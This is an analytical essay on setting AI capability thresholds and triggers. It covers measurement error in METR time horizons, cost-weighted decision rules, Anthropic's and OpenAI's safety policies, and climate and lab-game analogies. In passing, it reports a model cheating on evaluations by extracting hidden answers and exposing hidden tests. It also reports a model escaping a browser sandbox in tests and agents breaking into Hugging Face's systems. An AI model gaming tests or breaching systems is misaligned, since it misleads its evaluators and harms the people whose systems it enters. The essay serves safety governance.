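If a single reading gives a window of 8 months and half of the error variance is shared between readings, averaging four readings reduces the window to 6.3 months, and averaging more cannot reduce it below 5.7. Costa found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his audit of AI progress came from METR's programme, and he warns against treating them as independent replications.

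Errors shared across models affect comparisons less than they affect individual estimates. METR (2026) noted in January that differences between models are somewhat more certain than the separate error bars suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, it sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, so the pace of progress is easier to establish than the date of a crossing.

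Anthropic's error bars may also be too narrow. Anthropic refits its index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the middle 95% of the results. Any two refits share most of their data, so they agree more closely than refits on two fresh sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, this procedure without rescaling gives an interval about half as wide as the standard one. The AECI is more complicated than an average, but its true window could well be wider than nine months.

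### Where the error comes from

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the main weaknesses of its time-horizon estimates. The table converts its findings, and a later one about GPT-5.6 Sol, into months of progress, assuming the time horizon doubles every four months. The rows overlap, so they can't simply be added.

| Choice or error | Effect on the 50% time horizon | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
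| Which tasks are in the set | often a factor of 2 either way | 8 in total |
| Shape of the fitted curve | up to 35% lower | up to 2.5 |
| Errors in human task times | perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0–60% | about 2, possibly 0–5 |
| Leaving out public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 3 |
| Correction of March 2026 | up to 20% lower | up to 1.3 |
| How to score cheating (GPT-5.6 Sol) | from 11.3 to over 270 hours | over 18 |

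#### Few long tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Its set has about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and only those near the limit of a model's ability help much in locating that limit. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR's original data had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered for the leading models of 2025. In the newer set, only five tasks take 16 hours or more.

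A handful of tasks can change a result substantially. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop is just noise from a small sample.

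Human completion times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its experts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks whose length it had to estimate without a successful attempt, the factor is four.

#### The success rate

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is ten times as long at 50% success as at 80%, a gap that equals about 13 months of progress. Two organisations with the same twelve-hour cut point would therefore act about 13 months apart if one required 50% success and the other 80%.

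The two horizons aren't independent measurements either, because METR reads both off the same fitted curve. In one test, METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the original curve had to slope gently to fit those failures. Removing them let the curve drop more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter task length.

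A safety plan may need a much higher success rate, but METR says measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly marked.

#### Scoring rules

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

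METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Counting those attempts as successes gave a horizon of more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The three estimates span more than 18 months of progress, and the last interval covers more than three years.

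None of these scoring rules is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. An organisation with a trigger at 40 hours would have had to act under two of the rules but not under METR's usual one. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. That is a reasonable way to judge an ordinary model, but the long-term trend can't show whether a new model has departed from it.

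#### Later corrections

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about 1.3 months of progress. That is small compared with the other errors, but it affected models that METR had already reported on, so a model's estimate could have fallen back below a threshold after someone had acted on the crossing.

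The change of tasks two months earlier had a larger effect. Suppose an organisation had set its cut point at three hours. On the older tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes, and the first model above the cut point was Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025. On the newer tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose to 214 minutes. This moved the first crossing back to August, when METR had published GPT-5's original result, which was below the cut point and gave the organisation no reason to act.

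The organisation couldn't solve this by multiplying its old cut point by a fixed factor. Costa compared seven models on both task sets and found that each doubling on the older tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the newer ones. Older AECI scores also shift with each refit, as Epoch's do. Anthropic says these shifts are well within the error bars, but a half-point shift is enough to move Claude Mythos 5 across a line at 160.

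#### Tests and real work

Even a precise measurement can be of the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with company data on real research tasks. At 80% success, he puts the horizon on those tasks at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after some adjustments, and nine minutes inside Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Growth by a factor of 33 takes about 20 months at four months per doubling, and Naam thinks horizons on real work are growing more slowly than that. Whether this gap matters for a trigger depends on the danger, since breaking into a computer network may resemble METR's self-contained tasks more closely than running a research project does.

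### Why the first reading above the line often comes too early

People tend to date a crossing from the first model that scores above the line. If many models are close to the line, the first to score above it will often be one whose measurement error happened to raise its score.

Suppose the true trend reaches the cut point in June. Each reading has a standard error of half a doubling, or two months of progress, which is about the same as METR's for Claude Opus 4.5. A new model comes out every two months with a true capability exactly on the trend, and the errors are independent. The April model then has a 16% chance of scoring above the cut point by luck, and the February model has a 2% chance. The chance that at least one model scores above the cut point before June is 18%.

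If five developers each release such a model every two months, the chance of an early call rises to 63%, because there are more opportunities for a lucky result even though the models are no better. The chance also rises when an organisation follows several indices and acts on whichever crosses first.

The obvious remedy is to wait for confirmation. The table shows what that costs in this example.

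| Rule for declaring a crossing | Chance of declaring it early | Average timing |
|---|---|---|
| First reading above the line, one model every two months | 18% | 0.5 months late |
| First reading above the line, five models every two months | 63% | 1.5 months early |
| Three readings in a row above the line, one model every two months | almost none | 5.4 months late |

By the time three readings in a row have confirmed the crossing, the time horizon has grown to about two and a half times the cut point. A false alarm might do less harm than that delay, especially if the response is easy to reverse.

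These figures change if the readings share errors. If all five developers' readings are too high for the same reason, the extra readings add fewer chances of a lucky result. But three high readings in a row are weaker evidence of a crossing, since the same mistake may have produced all of them.

A similar effect occurs in the test itself. Extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so METR's longest tasks tend to include some whose length people overestimated. METR thinks this probably inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models, which are the most likely to set off a trigger.

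### How climate scientists date the 1.5 °C limit

Climate scientists have a similar problem with the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments promised to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. Natural variation, such as the periodic warming of the Pacific known as El Niño, can make a single year a tenth of a degree or more warmer than the trend. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change therefore dates the crossing to the middle of the first 20-year period whose average warming exceeds the limit.

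The first calendar year above 1.5 °C of warming was 2024. The World Meteorological Organization put that year at 1.55 °C, give or take 0.13 °C, but estimated long-term warming at only 1.34 to 1.41 °C. If the trend is about 0.25 °C a decade, long-term warming will reach 1.5 °C roughly four to six years after 2024. The crossing-window formula divides the 0.26 °C error range by 0.025 °C a year, which gives a window of about ten years for the 2024 reading. Part of that uncertainty comes from patchy nineteenth-century temperature records, an error that all modern years share.

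A 20-year average prevents a false alarm, but nobody can confirm the crossing until ten years after it has happened. In 2023, Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office and colleagues proposed avoiding this delay by combining observations from the past ten years with forecasts for the next ten. In 2025, Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues examined lower levels of warming that the world had already passed, and found that the first single year above each level fell within the 20-year period whose average reached it. They concluded that the world was most probably already inside such a period for 1.5 °C.

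A delay in confirming a crossing matters much more for AI than for the climate. The planet warms by about another quarter of a degree in ten years. An evaluator who averaged time horizons over just one year, and dated the average to the middle of that year, would confirm a crossing six months late, and the horizon would have nearly tripled by then.

Betts's approach is easier to adapt to AI than Bevacqua's. An evaluator could fit a trend to recent models, extend it a few months, and estimate the crossing date from the line instead of from any one model. Because this method assumes the trend will continue, its estimate would be too late when progress was speeding up. Bevacqua's method would need a record of many past crossings on a stable scale, and AI tests change too often to provide one.

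### Faster progress leaves less time

The crossing window narrows when progress speeds up. If the time horizon doubled every two months instead of every four, an error bar like Claude Opus 4.5's would give a window of about four months instead of eight. The crossing date would be more certain, but the danger depends on the model's ability, and its true horizon could still lie anywhere between 170 and 729 minutes.

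The time to respond also shrinks. Suppose new safeguards have a lead time of six months. In that time, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.7 if it doubles every eight months, and by a factor of eight if it doubles every two months. At the slower rate, the main difficulty is deciding whether capability has crossed the line, because the window lasts about 17 months and the response takes only six. At the faster rate, the window is shorter than the lead time, so someone who waited for the crossing could be too late even if they knew its exact date.

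Faster progress may not narrow the window, because models also outgrow the tests sooner. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, METR's error bar widened from 2.1 doublings to 3.7. With the wider error bar, progress would have to be almost 1.8 times as fast to keep the window at 8 months. New tasks would help, but METR describes creating them and timing people on them as very expensive, and timing an expert on a 40-hour task takes about 40 hours however fast AI improves.

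## Where to put the line, and what evidence should trip it

To place a level trigger, an organisation needs rough estimates of how long its response will take, how wrong its measurements may be, and how much worse it would be to act too late than too early. It doesn't need a natural threshold or the ability to tell exactly when capability crosses the chosen level.

### Working back from the danger point

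Suppose a company believes that a model with a time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, could do serious harm without new safeguards, and that those safeguards take nine months to build. If it starts building when the horizon reaches 167 hours, it will finish nine months too late. The cut point has to be lower than the danger point by the progress the company expects during the response. It has to be lower still because the true horizon may be longer than the measured one. For a measure that grows by doubling,

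cut point = danger point / (2^(lead time / doubling time) × error factor)

where the error factor is the number of times by which true capability might exceed the reading. Say it is three. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 4.8-fold in nine months, so the company divides 167 by 4.8 × 3 and gets about 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows only 2.4-fold, and the line can be at about 23 hours.

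On an index that rises in a straight line, such as the ECI, the company would subtract instead of dividing. With an invented danger point of 180, a pace of 14 points a year and 7 points for error, a company that needs nine months to respond would set its trigger at 180 − 10.5 − 7, or 162.5.

The 167-hour danger point is also only an example, but the other inputs are realistic. The top of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview is 3.2 times its central estimate, and the two doubling times are close to the recent and long-run estimates. At the faster pace, the company should have started work in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of about 12 hours. At the slower pace, the line is above 16 hours, beyond which METR doesn't consider its tasks reliable, so nobody could confidently say when a model had reached it.

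| Danger point | Response takes | Horizon doubles every | Cut point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 9 months | 7 months | 23 hours |
| 167 hours | 9 months | 4 months | 12 hours |
| 167 hours | 9 months | 2 months | 2.5 hours |
| 167 hours | 3 months | 4 months | 33 hours |
| 84 hours | 9 months | 4 months | 6 hours |

The danger point is usually the least certain input. If it might be half the company's estimate, the cautious approach is to double the error factor to six, which puts the line at about 6 hours. But that assumes both errors occur at full size and in the same direction. If they are independent, the company can combine them as

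error factor = exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 2)²)) ≈ 3.7

and set the line between 9 and 10 hours.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, similarly included a sixfold buffer in scale between its current models and a capability threshold. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the results. A rough estimate is better than a precise number nobody can support, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

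### Weighing the two mistakes

The calculation above doesn't justify an error factor of three rather than two or ten. The right factor depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let *p* be the probability that capability has already reached the level at which the response has to start. Let *C* be the cost of acting needlessly, and *D* the cost of failing to act when action was necessary. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected cost of waiting is *p* × *D*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

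*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

If *D* is 19 times *C*, the company should act as soon as the probability exceeds 5%.

To turn this into a trigger based on the measured horizon, take the example with a four-month doubling time. The company has to start when the true horizon reaches 35 hours, because nine months of growth will then take it to 167 hours. Suppose measurement errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 2.5% chance that the true horizon is more than three times the measured one.

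| Failing to act costs | Act when the probability exceeds | Reading at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1/19 as much as acting needlessly | 95% | 88 hours |
| the same | 50% | 35 hours |
| 4 times as much | 20% | 22 hours |
| 19 times as much | 5% | 14 hours |
| 99 times as much | 1% | 9.5 hours |

Nobody can reliably estimate the harm a catastrophe would do, but the line doesn't depend very strongly on that estimate. Raising *D* from 19 to 99 times *C* moves the line from 14 hours to 9.5, which is only about two months of progress. A mistake about the pace of progress can easily matter more.

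The first row describes someone who insists on being 95% sure before acting. This rule makes sense only if needless safeguards are 19 times as bad as a failure to protect people, yet people often treat it as the neutral, scientific attitude.

*C* is not negligible, though, because safeguards use computing power and engineers' time and sometimes block legitimate work. A bigger problem is that the developer bears most of *C*, while other people would suffer most of *D*. If *D* is 19 times *C* but the developer counts only a tenth of *D*, it will wait until the probability is about a third. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to set the ratio, or at least to see it.

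The formula also treats the choice as all or nothing. In practice, a company can take less burdensome measures when the probability is low, such as running more tests or restricting access, and save more burdensome ones for when it is higher. It can also delay a release for a month if a better test will be ready by then.

### Which way the doubt cuts

Under a *rule-out standard*, an organisation acts unless the evidence shows that capability has not crossed the line. Under a *rule-in standard*, it acts only once the evidence shows that capability has. If "shows" means 95% confidence in both cases, the readings in the table are 14 hours and 88 hours. At a four-month doubling time, the choice of standard changes the date of action by almost eleven months.

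Anthropic used a rule-out standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), unless Anthropic had determined that the model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

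Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's previous leading model, was far enough below the threshold not to need the safeguards, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company therefore decided to have the safeguards ready for its next leading model, whether or not that model needed them. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed unlike any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it couldn't rule this out, so it switched the safeguards on. The same standard did not require them for Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, which had improved less and did not approach the threshold.

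Anthropic kept the option of removing the safeguards if further tests cleared the model, and warned that such tests take longer as models approach a threshold. Under a rule-in standard, it would have released Claude Opus 4 with its old protections while testing continued. Nine months later, Anthropic still described the biological evidence as ambiguous.

Other developers reasoned in the same way. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

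OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra began in the same way but ended differently. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions wherever the model could act as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in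 place.

Twenty-five days later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model. Astra had achieved a perfect score on a benchmark in which models must exploit known flaws. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws. During this test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

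OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. If the company had waited for proof before strengthening its safeguards, it would have had to strengthen them in two days or postpone the release. OpenAI had another reason for delay besides the finding: it had paused some training after a separate incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

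The difference between the two cases probably comes more from the subject than from the companies. A working break-in on a test machine proves that a model can break into machines of that kind. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for biological weapons, so researchers have to rely on exam questions, harmless substitutes and experts' impressions. A rule-in standard might therefore delay action by a few weeks in cybersecurity, but in biology it might prevent action altogether.

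The wording of a threshold can also make either standard hard to apply. OpenAI's definition, for example, doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared leading developers' cybersecurity thresholds and found that most are stated in words rather than numbers. An exception is Magic, which develops AI for coding and includes among its conditions that a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when they are getting close. They propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a probability for each event given the ones before it. The network would use test results and information about attackers to estimate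 the risk. In principle a company could then compare a probability with *C*/(*C* + *D*), although experts would have to guess many of the numbers that go into the network.

### The zone of ambiguity

The two standards disagree whenever the evidence is too weak to settle the matter. In February 2026 Anthropic explained that it was in this position with biological risk. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high.

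A calculation shows why this happens as models improve. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and runs a test that 95% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones would pass. A pass raises the probability of danger to 67%. If harmless models then become more knowledgeable and 80% of them pass, a pass raises the probability only to 34%, so the company learns almost nothing. Easy tests stop providing reassurance long before anyone has a test that can prove danger.

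Anthropic looked for stronger evidence and supported a large trial in a biology laboratory. The results were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If a study takes eight months and the time horizon doubles every four months, then by the time it ends, the newest models have four times the time horizon of the model it tested.

Slow studies are still useful, mainly as evidence that later models are dangerous. If a trial finds that an old model substantially helps novices, a more capable successor without new safeguards probably does too. But a finding that the old model gives no help is little evidence about the successor, so slow studies can rarely rule out danger from later models.

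The same doubt weakened Anthropic's case that governments and competitors should act, and better wording probably could not have avoided this. A company that cannot show its model is safe can reasonably spend its own money on precautions, but a competitor asked to act can easily reply that it has seen no proof of danger.

Another weakness of a rule-out standard is that it works as a trigger only while some models can still pass. In a separate note in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out confidently that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it judged that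 the model had crossed the threshold. Once no new model can be cleared, the action that a rule-out standard triggers becomes a permanent requirement. That may be right when the action is a report, but halting development on the same basis would be a much bigger decision.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. Under the old version, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

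The gap between these lists is clearest for AI that could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models and to advise governments about the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not use or steal a model for this purpose, which it thinks would probably require much stronger security. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet the industry recommendations on its own.

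The company also replaced fixed lists of future safeguards with regular risk reports and public goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It explained that the old policy would eventually have required measures that no single company could provide. As an example, it cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

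Well before the rewrite, when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of loosening its promises. Two months earlier, the company had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds don't naturally come in neat levels. When the article appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but the difference matters a great deal for any other promise that takes effect only when a model officially crosses the threshold.

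A more serious objection to the 2026 version is that it doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay development when Anthropic is unsure about its competitors. Anthropic commits to delay, where necessary, if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It also commits to delay until it matches its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Under the old policy, doubt about a model meant more safeguards, but a rule-in standard now governs delay, the most expensive action. Anthropic can still pause in other cases and says it would strongly consider doing so, but no trigger requires it to.

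Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. This could well be true, but it is a separate argument from the one about ambiguous tests, since even a perfect test would not have made competitors stop. The company says this collective problem drove the change. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint unless someone verifies and enforces it. If so, the old promise might not have held under that pressure, and Anthropic is at least more honest about this in the new version.

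### An experiment on uncertain thresholds

Economists have tested in the laboratory how uncertainty about a threshold affects cooperation. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend and another €20 that they could not spend. They could contribute up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

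Some groups knew the threshold was exactly 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay in a range around 150, with every value equally likely, and a computer drew the number after they had contributed. Before buying chips, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

| Threshold | Groups that made certain of avoiding the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
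|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With the 145–155 range, the six groups that did not guarantee their safety still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20, to 140–160, was enough to destroy cooperation, and every group suffered the loss.

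Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted this from the students' incentives. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Suppose the other players have contributed their share of the chips needed for certain safety. If the range is *w* chips wide, each chip that a player holds back adds 1/*w* to the chance of losing €15. Buying it is worthwhile only if

15/*w* ≥ 0.95, or *w* ≤ 15.8

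Ranges of 0 and 10 are below this limit, and ranges of 20, 30 and 100 are above it. The students as a group would have gained from full safety even with the widest range. If everyone had bought all 20 chips, each would have gone home with €30, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any. But with a range of 100, a single expensive chip reduced its buyer's expected loss by only €0.15.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect in the same researchers' earlier study, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that cooperation suffered particularly when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. AI developers are in roughly that position, since there is no agreed probability distribution for the danger point.

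Better information can help if it is precise enough. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a similar game over ten rounds in groups of six. Most groups first learned only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of them received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. A warning that placed the threshold within 10% of $120 increased cooperation and reduced the chance of disaster, though not reliably, while one that placed it within 30% did not help. METR's intervals are far wider than either, so a modest improvement in AI tests might not change anyone's behaviour.

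The comparison with AI is loose, however. In the game, cooperation can survive a wider range of uncertainty when players have more to lose. If the students had stood to lose €30 instead of €15, the limit would have been 31.6 chips, and theory would have predicted success in the 135–165 range. A developer has far more at stake than a student if it believes a catastrophe would destroy its business or kill its staff, but it may not believe this.

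The uncertain threshold in these games corresponds to the danger point, not the cut point. Developers can agree on an exact cut point without knowing where the danger is, which removes at least one source of disagreement. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups were modestly more likely to reach a final target when they also had to reach an intermediate one halfway through. But those groups knew both targets exactly. Crossing a chosen line, unlike crossing a real tipping point, also brings no automatic penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries need enforcement when uncertainty is large, such as the trade restrictions that protected the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement would probably need some equivalent, as well as a way for developers to check one another's measurements.

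### Do early lines wear out their welcome?

A company that sets its line early enough to allow for lead time and measurement error will usually cross it before there is any danger. If it acts when the probability of danger is 5%, it should expect to find in 19 cases out of 20 that it didn't yet need to act. Staff and governments may learn to ignore such alarms. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

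The objection has some force, but "false" is a misleading word for most of these alarms, because if capability is rising steadily, an alarm that is wrong today may be right in a few months. In the example above, the 5% rule makes the company start its safeguards at a reading of 14 hours instead of 35, which on its best estimate is about five months earlier than necessary. The company wastes five months of running costs, but not the cost of building the safeguards, which it would have had to build anyway.

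An alarm stays false if the test measures the wrong thing. A model might answer every question about virology and still be no help to a novice in a laboratory. A company that keeps paying for safeguards against such a model should eventually say that the alarm was false. Anthropic's willingness to withdraw ASL-3 was useful for this reason.

Honest wording also protects credibility. In August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, which would still have been true if later tests had cleared Astra. If it had announced that Astra was Critical and then retracted the claim, people would have had more reason to doubt its next warning. An organisation can also publish in advance how often it expects to act early, so that people don't see each unneeded precaution as a mistake.

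The most effective remedy is to respond faster, because this allows a later line with the same protection. Cutting the lead time in the first example from nine months to three raises the cut point from 12 hours to 33. Anthropic did something like this when it started on the ASL-3 safeguards before it had a model that might need them. Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments prepare similarly by working out which powers they would need across many different AI crises, instead of forecasting which crisis will come. In their small pilot study, which covered 13 of 65 government capabilities, they judged that governments could seldom use these capabilities in time without specific preparation. They consider these results tentative, since at most two people rated each capability. But governments can prepare, for example by deciding who has the authority to shut down a rogue model, without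 anyone agreeing on a threshold.

### Acting by the calendar

Another way to avoid arguments about whether a model has crossed a threshold is to act on a schedule. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, even if no model has reached a threshold. Each report covers the company's released models, as well as internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned AI or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic has to assess the remaining risk, say whether it believes it has crossed any of its thresholds, and explain whether the benefits justify continuing.

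A date is unambiguous, so nobody can dispute whether the trigger has been met. Regular reviews also make it harder to put off an awkward discussion, and they can catch an internal model that a trigger based on public releases would miss. For a small organisation without its own tests, a fixed date to reconsider its plans may be the only trigger it can use.

However, a report is a fairly weak response. The calendar requires Anthropic to publish its reasoning, but not to slow down or add a safeguard if that reasoning is worrying. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going on relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the company's board and a separate trust must also approve it. Independent outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model beyond the automated-research threshold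 and has significant redactions, or if the trust asks for it. The calendar therefore determines when people look at the evidence, but thresholds still matter for what happens next.

Capability can also rise a long way between two dates. Anthropic partly allows for this with extra reports, which it must publish when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Both conditions depend on what counts as "significantly", so Anthropic still faces a smaller version of the problem of judging when a line has been crossed.

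More frequent reviews can make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months, and in 2024 the company missed one deadline by three days while it improved the tests. It then extended the interval to six months, or a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), because under the shorter interval its teams had put testing often ahead of testing well. That reason is sensible, but the interval between tests adds to the lead time, because a model can pass the cut point the day after a test and nobody will know until the next one. With a nine-month response and a four-month doubling time, the company in the first example would have to lower its line from 12 hours to 7 if it tested every three months, and to 4 if it tested every six.

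With a fixed schedule, capability also rises further between reviews as progress speeds up, even if the company never misses a review.

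## Triggers on the rate of change

Fixed thresholds and fixed schedules both assume a certain rate of AI progress. If AI improves twice as fast as expected, a company gets half the warning it planned for, even if its threshold was right when it was chosen. One remedy is to make the rate of progress itself a trigger for action.

A *rate trigger* fires when capability improves faster than a set pace. An organisation can state the pace as a speed, such as 25 ECI points a year, or as a *slope ratio*, which is the recent rate of improvement divided by the earlier rate. A trigger at a slope ratio of 2 fires when progress has become twice as fast. An *increment trigger* fires whenever capability has advanced by a set amount since the last check, such as 7 points, however long that takes.

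### Why watch the pace?

People who disagree about which capability level is dangerous can still agree that faster progress is a reason to hurry. Suppose the best model scores 160, and one expert puts the danger point at 170 while another puts it at 200. At 14 points a year, the first expert expects to reach it in about nine months and the second in almost three years. At 28 points a year, they expect it in about four months and 17 months. The faster pace halves the time each expects to have left, so neither has to persuade the other about the danger point before they act.

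Level triggers also depend on the pace of progress. In the earlier ECI example, the line was at 162.5 because the company expected 14 points a year. At 28 points a year, with everything else unchanged, it should be at 152. If the best model scores 158 when the pace doubles, the company should already have started work, but it will wait if it looks only at its old line.

Faster progress may also be a sign that AI has begun to improve itself, although a company can get the same speedup by hiring researchers and buying chips, as Burtsev's model shows.

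### Steady progress never trips it

If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 129 days for five years, it would grow from 17 hours to about 150 years of full-time work. The slope ratio would stay at 1, so a rate trigger would never fire. An organisation whose only trigger is on the rate therefore accepts, perhaps without meaning to, any level of capability that AI reaches at the usual speed.

A slope ratio can also return to normal while a real acceleration continues. If the ECI speeds up from 14 to 28 points a year and stays there, the ratio of its slope over the last six months to its slope over the six months before will reach 2 six months after the change. Half a year later, both periods fall after the change and the ratio is back to 1. The baseline has shifted again, and the remedy is again to keep the earlier period fixed. A trigger set at a speed of 25 points a year doesn't have this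 problem, because it stays met for as long as the ECI rises by 28 points a year.

### "Faster" depends on the scale

Four models released six months apart might have time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Progress is steady if we count in doublings, at one per release, but accelerating if we count in hours, because the gains are 1, 2 and 4. Two organisations using different units could therefore track the same models and disagree about whether a rate trigger had fired, without either making a mistake.

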